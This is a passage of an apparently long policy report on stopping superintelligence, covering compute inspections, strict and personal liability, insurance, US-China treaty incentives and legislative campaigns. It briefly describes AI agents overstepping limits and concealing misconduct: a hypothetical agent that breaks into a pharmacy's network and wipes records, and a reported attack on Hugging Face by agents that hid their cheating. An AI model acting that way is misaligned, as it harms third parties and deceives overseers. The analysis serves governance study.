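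For every 10 million H100-equivalents in the world, the missing 1.5% would still be 150,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks if someone brought them together. The world's stock of AI chips is also growing quickly. If it grew tenfold in two years, as in one forecast, and inspectors found the same share, ten times as many chips would stay hidden.

The evidence supports the optimists about monitoring large, declared data centres, but it favours the pessimists about small clusters. A cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP would therefore be much easier to enforce than one of 10^24.

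Governments could test much of this without a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of data centres, in which inspectors would check randomly chosen racks for tampering. If a fraction f of the racks in a large data centre have been tampered with, the chance of finding at least one tampered rack by checking n of them is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance of detection, inspectors would need to check about 300 racks if 1% had been tampered with, and about 3,000 if 0.1% had.

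A useful trial would take place in a working data centre with real customers. The owner would declare what the chips were doing, and a separate team would secretly start a training run on some of them or remove a few racks. The inspectors would try to find out what had changed. Organisers could count the violations the inspectors missed and the false alarms they raised, and measure how much confidential information they saw. If inspectors missed large training runs even with full access, the rest of the enforcement system could not make up for it.

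A second trial could test the search for undeclared chips. A government would ask the owners of some clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100s to stay off a trial register, then count how many its investigators found in 100 days. If they missed most of the clusters of 100 or more H100s, Plan A's estimate would look much too high. To test whether monitors can detect decentralised training, researchers could run a small, legal job across several sites and ask monitors to identify those sites from network traffic and power use alone. Repeating this with each new training method would show whether detection was keeping up.

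## Whether strict and personal liability would deter developers

Governments would need years to set up chip inspections, but people can already sue developers whose AI harms them. Aguirre therefore wants legislators to use liability to make the most dangerous projects too risky for companies while regulators prepare stricter rules.

### Who pays after an accident

Suppose a delivery company builds an AI agent on a developer's model and runs it on a cloud provider's computers. The company tells the agent to find out why a pharmacy chain's orders are late. The agent breaks into the chain's network and wipes its records, which costs the chain $10 million.

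Under fault-based liability, the pharmacy must prove that at least one of the three companies failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. If all three were careful, the pharmacy bears the loss. Under strict liability, the pharmacy must prove only that the agent caused the loss.

Suppose a court finds the developer 60% responsible, the delivery company 30% and the cloud provider 10%, and the delivery company is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the pharmacy recovers $7 million of the $10 million it is owed. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full amount from the developer, which must then try to recover the others' shares.

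Contracts can shift the cost again. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains, in a July 2026 summary of its model bill on strict liability, that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the AI model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility is even harder to divide if the model is free to download.

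### Aguirre's scheme

Keep the Future Human proposes classifying the creation or running of AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. American courts already put blasting with explosives in this category. Liability would be strict, joint and several for everyone who creates, provides or hosts such a system, but not for end users. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also order a company to stop work that endangered the public.

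A developer could return to fault-based liability through any of five safe harbors.

| Safe harbor | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Small | Training and running compute at least ten times below Aguirre's caps |
| Weak | Performance below human expert level at the intended tasks |
| Narrow | A fixed and quite limited set of tasks |
| Passive | Very little ability to act without a person, even after modest modification |
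| Safe | Proof of safety, or an analysis showing negligible expected harm |

Credible estimates are enough for the "small" harbor. For the others, a government agency or an auditor it has accredited would have to approve a safety case.

The "small" harbor could be far too generous. Aguirre's cap on training is 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold could be as high as 10^26. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than that to train. Some of today's strongest models might therefore be exempt from strict liability because of their size alone, although Aguirre's rule for counting the models they learned from would disqualify some of them. Lawmakers could choose a much lower threshold.

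Aguirre thinks liability is the fastest measure because a legislature could pass it before anyone had written detailed standards. By comparison, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. Later, complying with regulations could become a safe harbor from liability. But Keep the Future Human also calls liability "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public". Lawsuits take years, and large companies can often afford the damages.

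### The limit set by a firm's assets

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If a firm worth W has a probability p of causing harm H, its expected loss from lawsuits is p × H when H is smaller than W, and p × W when H is larger.

For example, a firm worth $500 billion with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm expects to lose $1 billion. If the possible harm is $5 trillion, the expected harm is $50 billion, but the firm expects to lose only $5 billion because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Its expected loss is the same if the possible harm is $50 trillion. Liability alone would therefore not persuade the firm to spend $10 billion to eliminate the risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The firm's leaders would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful that liability would not strengthen.

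In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The totals below, in millions of dollars, add the cost of each programme to the expected damages. The fault-based column applies only if courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

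| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Firm's total, strict | Firm's total, fault-based | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 400 |

The firm's cheapest choice is the basic programme under strict liability but the advanced one under fault-based liability, or negligence, because a careful firm then owes nothing. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring fault-based liability when a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer.

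However, the example shows how little either rule can do. Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but it costs $200 million and the firm never expects to lose more than $100 million in court. If courts demanded that programme, the firm would be better off choosing the basic one and risking having to pay damages.

Liability could even make a firm more reckless after an accident. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it might speed up development to try to earn enough to survive.

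### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when their AI causes a smaller harm, because they couldn't pay after the catastrophe itself. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI that tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. If a jury also finds that using this AI carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

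American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple is 200. The award also depends heavily on a guess about the risk, since a jury that put it at 2% instead of 0.2% would award $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate with less evidence, because they make it before the system has failed.

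Weil's calculation also assumes that using such a system nearly always ends in a lawsuit. If only one use in ten did, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could multiply the award by ten, but the company might then be unable to pay.

Weil accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* on LessWrong, Weil also accepted that companies might prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil responds that the punitive damages should depend on how closely the two risks are linked.

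### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also make developers buy insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A company would then pay for a model's risk as soon as it deployed the model. If nobody would insure a model, the company could deploy it only if its investors put up the money instead.

Suppose the law required developers to carry $50 billion of insurance, and an insurer put the chance of a total loss at 1% a year. The premium would be at least $500 million a year, and halving the risk could save the developer $250 million a year. Insurance raises the limit on what victims can collect but doesn't remove it, because an insurer can go bankrupt too. Probably no insurer could credibly promise to pay $5 trillion, so requiring that much insurance would amount to a ban.

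Insurance that starts at deployment also wouldn't cover accidents during development. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

Nuclear power is the best-known precedent. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of nuclear plants to buy insurance and limits their liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above the limit. Operators must also contribute to a shared fund if any plant has a serious accident, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Ramakrishnan and two co-authors suggested the act in 2024 as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Limiting developers' liability would give them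 less reason to learn how.

Aguirre's precedent is American law on hazardous transport, which imposes strict liability on carriers of explosives, petrol, poisons and radioactive waste. Companies still carry petrol because they can insure against accidents and pass the cost on to customers. By analogy, strict liability would stop a company from building AGI only if it expected to lose more in court than it earned. That is less likely for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than its assets.

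### Personal liability and court orders

An executive cannot pay more in damages than they own, which is usually much less than the company owns. But the company cannot serve an executive's prison sentence, and bankruptcy does not cancel it.

Aguirre's standard of gross negligence may be hard to meet if every leading company takes the same risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a clearer test, under which directors would be personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not employed independent experts to look for that kind of danger. Either rule would do little to deter an executive who believed the system was safe.

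A court can order work to stop before any harm occurs, and the order does not depend on anyone's wealth. But the judge would have to decide that a system was dangerous before it had hurt anyone, which is as hard as the decision ControlAI would give its regulator.

### Strict liability or negligence

Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that nobody knows how to prevent, because a court cannot blame a developer for omitting a precaution that does not exist. Strict liability would also reward companies for inventing better precautions. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite such a danger can itself be negligent. For example, a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

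They also disagree about causation. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have prevented the harm. Weil thinks this will often be impossible because nobody fully understands how the models work. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have eased similar burdens. For instance, when a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Ramakrishnan would also let juries infer carelessness whenever a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. That would remove much of the practical difference between the two rules.

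Ramakrishnan also objects that developers receive only part of the benefit of their models. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold a model that did more good than harm. Weil would subsidise the benefits instead.

Any kind of liability can discourage companies from looking for dangers, since their own test results may help victims sue them. This is a serious problem while companies hold most of the knowledge about AI's risks. Aguirre's safe harbors would partly counteract this effect, because a developer would need test results to obtain one.

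Strict liability could also end the release of powerful open-weight models. A university or small company could hardly accept unlimited liability for a free model that strangers might modify. Keep the Future Human would not exempt open models from safety rules, and assumes that people will remove any safeguard they can. The publisher of a capable open model would struggle to claim the "passive" harbor, since users can easily turn the model into an agent.

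Ramakrishnan describes a case in which strict liability would encourage risk instead of deterring it. When a hacker uses a model through its developer's own service, the service can keep a record. If the hacker downloads the model instead, there is no such record, and victims may be unable to prove which model caused the damage. A selfish developer might therefore prefer open release, because the damage would be harder to trace to the developer. Under a negligence rule, a jury could at least find the developer careless for choosing the riskier release.

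### The law in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, ordinary negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability law would also apply if AI counts as a product, but courts have not settled whether it does. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A California law from 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

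The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But existing law may not be strong enough, according to legal experts interviewed for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). For example, the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an AI agent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's warning that if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted, it might turn out that "no one could be liable".

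Several proposals in Congress would change this, including the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025. The act would classify AI systems as products. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. In the pharmacy example, a dismissal could leave the developer to pay alone.

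Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill is closer to Aguirre's scheme. It would allow strict liability claims and make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. It would also override contracts that unreasonably limit liability.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy covers only hacking but includes criminal liability, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

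The Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold developers of the most powerful AI strictly liable only if their AI caused catastrophic harm, which is when they are least likely to be able to pay.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must still show a defect, but a court can presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Unlike Aguirre, the EU exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability, and the Law Commission of England and Wales announced a review of product liability.

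### What courts and insurers would need

Two auditors would have to agree on whether a model was autonomous or general, and no accepted test yet ensures that they would. The "passive" safe harbor also needs a definition of "modest modification". Under one possible standard, engineers would have a fixed budget and one week to turn the model into an agent, and the model would not qualify if they succeeded.

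Insurers need to know how often AI accidents happen, how much they cost and how many could happen at once. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, most of them unrelated, but a fault in one popular AI model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Reports of near misses would help insurers estimate such risks. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but liability gives them a reason to say as little as possible. Researchers could test whether insurers can price these risks by asking several to quote independently for the same models. If the quotes differed a hundredfold, the premiums would be a poor guide to which models were dangerous.

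Safe harbors also depend on auditors whom courts can trust. Ramakrishnan notes that many outside experts used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to study the models. An agency that accredited auditors would therefore need rules on conflicts of interest and a legal right of access to the models.

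## Whether the United States, China and others would sign and comply

No court can make the United States or China stop building AI, so both governments would have to choose to stop, and each would have to expect the other to keep its word.

### The fear of stopping alone

A simple game shows the difficulty. Suppose a country gains 10 points if it wins a race to superintelligence and loses 10 if it loses the race. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win, so the average is zero. In a catastrophe, each country loses 100 points, and a catastrophe is equally likely whether one country races or both do. The table gives the average result for the United States. China's results are the same with the roles reversed.

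| | Risk of catastrophe 1% | Risk of catastrophe 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −1 | −20 |
| Only the United States races | +8.9 | −12 |
| Only China races | −10.9 | −28 |

If the risk is 1%, each country does better by racing, whether or not the other does, although both would be slightly better off if both halted. If the risk is 20%, racing alone is worse than a mutual halt, so neither wants to cheat. But if one country races, the other still does better by racing too, so each will halt only if it trusts the other to halt.

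With these numbers, a government that puts the risk from superintelligence at p should halt if it thinks the chance that its rival will halt is above (1 − p) ÷ 10p. This threshold rises as p falls, from 40% when p is 20% to 90% when p is 10%. If p is below about 9%, the government should not halt even if it is certain that its rival will.

Penalties can replace some of that trust. Suppose inspectors stop any secret project they catch, and the government running it also loses 5 points. A government that puts the risk at 1% would still gain by cheating unless it had at least a 64% chance of getting caught. A penalty of 20 points would lower that threshold to 31%.

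The table leaves out the ordinary benefits of better AI, such as new medicines. If those benefits were worth more than one point, a government that put the risk at 1% would prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt, and would not sign however good the inspections were. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They think leaders who understood the danger would act.

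### Whether two countries are enough

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that if these two agreed, nearly every other country would follow. The two could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on countries that refused. This is plausible while other countries depend on them and their partners for chips, but less so as algorithms improve and a dangerous project needs fewer chips.

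A pause by the United States alone would gain much less. In 2025, MIRI estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and estimates from 2026 range from two months to a year. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the model-ranking site Arena, said such models might now be only two to three months behind, down from six to nine. In the same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead over Chinese rivals at 6 to 12 months. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* put the gap at four months.

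The size of the US lead over China also depends on the task. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the Chinese model scored 32.2% in British and American tests of hacking ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Its successor took 93 days to match one American model but still trailed the best by 11 or 12 points on another index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

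Six months is therefore still a reasonable estimate, though perhaps a generous one for everyday tasks. It is less certain how long China would take to catch up with a country that had stopped. Chinese developers might slow down without new American models to learn from, or speed up if American researchers and investors moved abroad.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses that term for all AI, so the talks are not specifically about superintelligence. The Chinese government's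 version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the term "AI".

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account, republished by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention the commitment on military decisions.

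These steps resemble the joint declaration and secure lines at the start of MIRI's staged plan, but the announcements did not include chip tracking or notice of large training runs.

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a halt. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

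Xi's language is friendlier to a treaty, but at the same summit he called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged countries to use it more widely. China would also benefit from slowing a competitor that is ahead. Its calls for cooperation on safety are therefore weak evidence that it would stop its own companies.

### How A Narrow Path would work in China

Even a government that signed in good faith would have to enforce the treaty at home. In 2025, ControlAI and the research group Apart Research held a hackathon to look for weaknesses in *A Narrow Path*. One participant examined how the plan's first phase would work in China's political system.

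ControlAI wants regulators independent enough to shut down a company, but Chinese regulators answer to political leaders and face pressure from local governments and businesses. As examples, the participant cites attempts to regulate electricity independently in the early 2000s and the cancelled share sale of the financial company Ant Group in 2020. China also tends to enforce its existing AI rules in bursts, when the leadership demands it. An AI regulator might begin by overlooking one under-reported training run and end up concealing a much more dangerous project.

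The proposed solution is to copy how China regulates its civil nuclear industry. The regulators are technically competent and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they are not independent, because they belong to ministries led by the Communist Party. An AI treaty could require competence and outside checks instead of independence.

Local officials could also weaken compliance, because their careers depend partly on growth and investment. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting pollution and switching off air monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors. A province with a successful AI company might similarly protect it, for example by delaying inspections. The participant suggests that the treaty's international body offer local authorities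 equipment and training, which would also let the body see what those authorities were doing.

Companies might not police themselves either. The online retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors, and its internal oversight was too weak to prevent this. An AI company could evade the limits by using smuggled chips, or by training several models below the legal threshold and combining them. Chips that keep records of training might help, and the Party committees already inside many technology companies could be given the job of making sure managers obey the treaty.

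The participant considers shifts in national incentives the biggest challenge. While China struggles to make enough advanced chips, it has a good reason to stay in a treaty that gives it access to foreign ones. Once it can make its own, it loses less by leaving. The United States is already in that position. The treaty would therefore need strong sanctions and lasting rewards from the start, such as senior roles in ControlAI's joint laboratory, exclusive use of the best safety-tested models and a promised share of the wealth from safe AGI.

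American policy may already be weakening this incentive. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because China is trying to develop its own. He thinks China's chips are "probably many years behind", so China may still value access to foreign ones for now.

The pollution case suggests that Beijing can control local officials when it wants to, so committed leaders could probably solve most of these problems. But if the leaders themselves decided to cheat, central inspectors and Party committees would not prevent it and might help hide it. Foreign inspectors would still be necessary, as in MIRI's draft. The participant also warns that the United States may be the greater obstacle to a treaty, and that assuming China would not comply could ruin negotiations before they start.

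### What earlier treaties checked

Arms control offers some evidence about how well states keep such promises.

| Treaty | What inspectors could check | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear material at declared sites and, in many countries since 1997, signs of undeclared material | Iraq and Iran hid nuclear work; North Korea left and tested a bomb in 2006 |
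| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared weapons, their destruction, and chemical plants | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Destruction of missiles, and traffic leaving former missile factories | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | Numbers of missiles and bombers, and data from missile tests | It expired in 2009, and its last successor in 2026 |

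Inspectors were best at counting large objects that states had declared. Hidden programmes were often discovered in other ways. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA relied on intelligence from member states, including satellite images, to investigate secret work in Iran and North Korea. Large data centres are about as easy to count as missile silos, but small clusters of chips, like biological laboratories, are harder to find and count. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

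Detecting a violation often did not stop it. Other governments knew what North Korea and Syria had done but could not agree on a strong enough response. In the game above, a high chance of detection deters nobody unless a penalty follows.

START was also easier to verify than an AI treaty would be. It left each side with thousands of nuclear warheads, so hiding a few more would have made little difference. An AI treaty would need to catch a much higher share of violations, because a single hidden project that succeeded in building superintelligence could be decisive.

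### Force as a last resort

Article XII of MIRI's draft deals with anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including states that never signed. If there is credible evidence of an attempt, parties may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in an emergency, they must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

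Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues include them because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, especially of leaders who do not believe superintelligence is dangerous. Stating the threat also lets them set limits on it. An attacker must use no more force than necessary, try to avoid harming civilians, and not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must also announce its targets and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules, and the Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards.

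These safeguards leave a serious danger of escalation. The attacker judges the evidence itself, and the review comes too late to prevent a mistake. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The council's consensus rule could also let the United States or China block a finding against itself. States outside the treaty have not promised to refrain from retaliating, and some have nuclear weapons. For its legal basis, the draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter describes this as a response to an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers less immediate threats.

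Force may only delay a determined state. The Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, yet Israel and the United States still saw a need to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. An AI project would be even harder to destroy if its developers had copied the model elsewhere. The threat of force is most believable against weaker states. Against the United States or China, it would carry much the same risk of war as relying on sabotage without a treaty.

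### What researchers would need to find out

Governments need to know how long they would have to respond if a country expelled its inspectors. A country with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month and would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 in seven hours. The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so the state could break the limit before it had to reply. The coalition would have a few weeks to stop a run of 10^26 FLOP, but nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take.

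By comparison, the 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Scher and colleagues suggest that dismantling existing AI chips and the industry that makes them could extend the delay to a decade or more. Researchers could estimate how many months each less drastic measure, such as keeping data centres in third countries, would add.

Research on sharing benefits would have to find out what other countries want in return for giving up advanced AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises to help its members with peaceful nuclear technology, but some AI benefits would also help a country cheat on an agreement. Access to a model over the internet is easier to withdraw than chips that have already been delivered. Researchers could offer officials from countries such as India and Brazil different packages in simulated negotiations, and see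 which they would accept and whether their countries would stay in the agreement once they could make their own chips.

The numbers in the payoff table are invented, and better ones would have to come from the people who make the decisions. Researchers could ask American and Chinese officials how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what evidence would change their minds. They could also run exercises in which players receive uncertain reports of a secret project, to see how many false alarms it takes before players abandon an agreement. The new incident channel offers an easier test. If the two governments agreed on which incidents to report, each could compare the other's warnings with its own intelligence.

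## From plan to law: blueprints or campaign documents

A government that decided to stop superintelligence would need a law to pass or a treaty to sign. The plans differ in how much of the text they supply. Some are meant mainly to persuade people, while a blueprint has to specify what officials should do.

Officials would look for at least five things in a blueprint: definitions that an inspector can apply to a particular model, a named body with the legal authority to act, a budget, a sequence showing what must be ready before each step, and a plan for failures, such as a company cheating or another country refusing to join. In the rough scores below, 2 means a government lawyer could start drafting from what the plan provides, 1 means much is missing, and 0 means there is little or nothing to use.

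| Plan | Definitions | Authority | Budget | Sequence | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A Narrow Path, with ControlAI's brief | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the Future Human | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The statement's organisers left out the details on purpose, so its zeros are not a criticism. MIRI's draft scores highest because it is written as a treaty. Its inspectors count chips and computation, so they do not have to recognise superintelligence, and it sets out what members may do to a violator. It loses a point because its stages have no dates. ControlAI's plan loses a point because its first phase needs tests that scientists would not develop until the third. Aguirre sets exact caps, but his risk tiers are imprecise and his first step is only a request to companies.

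Funding gets the least attention. ControlAI suggests that fees from AI companies could fund the regulator it proposes. One reader of *A Narrow Path* proposed that GUARD, the plan's joint international laboratory, should sell shares and subscriptions. That might raise a lot of money, but it would also give the laboratory a commercial reason to hurry, which is one of the things the plan is meant to remove.

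### How well A Narrow Path supports its case

Another reader checked the sources for factual claims in the introduction to *A Narrow Path* and judged about half the claims accurate and supported. The introduction supports its claim that people can create AI that rivals humanity, for instance, with a March 2023 magazine article about someone who gave ChatGPT an IQ test. It gives no source for its estimate that superintelligence might cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader thought the first claim was probably true and the second might be, but that the introduction showed neither.

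The reader did accept the introduction's claims that scientists and industry leaders acknowledge the risk of extinction and that companies say superintelligence is a matter of "when", not "if". Someone else disputed the second claim because one of its two sources was a personal essay by an Anthropic employee and both were full of phrases such as "I expect". The same person argued in the introduction's defence that a missing reference does not show that a writer is indifferent to the truth.

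The check covered only a handful of claims, and the reader thought the plan was about as careful as other writing on AI policy. The check suggests that the introduction is meant to persuade, but has little bearing on whether the licences would work, which depends much more on the missing tests.

When Miotti and his co-authors released the plan, they wrote that nobody had a full solution and that people needed to "iterate on better answers". They wrote the plan because they had found no other that tried to cover the whole problem. ControlAI also helped run the 2025 hackathon, where one entry called the plan's rules on capabilities technically unsound and another expressed doubt that Chinese regulators could be independent enough. A first draft can fairly be incomplete, but the plan needs to be corrected before a legislature uses it.

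### One lawmaker at a time

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is a method for getting such measures passed. Campaigners first design policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position. Anyone can do this in their own country without joining ControlAI.

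More than 20 UK parliamentarians, from both Houses and several parties, supported ControlAI's pilot campaign in under three months. ControlAI says this was more than one in three of those it briefed, so it had probably briefed about 60. By December 2025, the number of supporters had passed 100.

A success rate of one in three is high for a small organisation with an alarming message, though lawmakers who agree to a meeting may already be interested. If ControlAI briefed all 650 members of the House of Commons and persuaded a third, it would have about 217 supporters, more than 100 short of a majority. In Britain the government usually decides which bills get enough time to pass, so a few ministers could matter more than many backbenchers. ControlAI has therefore begun to approach the executive too.

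The supporters also agreed to less than the plan requires. They recognised a risk of extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but a lawmaker could do both and still vote against a ban.

ControlAI has drafted bills for the UK and the US. It wants the UK bill to turn its policies into law. Its campaign page lists four policies: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on dangerous capabilities and precursors, a duty to show before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities, and licences for advanced development.

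Two of these are softer than the corresponding rules in ControlAI's brief on a new regulator. One covers only superintelligence built "deliberately", so a company that built one by accident would not break it. The brief prohibits any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, whatever its developer intended. The brief also requires a safety case before development, not just before a company runs the model. Under the softer rule, a company could train a dangerous model and keep it, and somebody might steal it.

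A campaign group's draft has no legal standing until a minister or a member of Parliament introduces it. The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The idea has gone further in the US Congress, where the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence first appeared as a quotation in a draft bill. The bill, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) and dated 24 March, would impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Its opening findings, which give Congress's reasons for acting but do not forbid anything, quote the statement and the 2023 pause letter.

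In September, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed prohibiting superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had tried to hide their cheating.

The definition seems to have changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), a summary released with the announcement on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That test would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. When the two lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September, the test covered only systems that exceed human ability, according to *Sen. Bernie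 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) and *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026). The sponsors kept a separate test, which covered AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

| Subject | The Act | Closest provisions in the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | ControlAI's ban on surpassing human intelligence; MIRI's definition, which resembles the second half |
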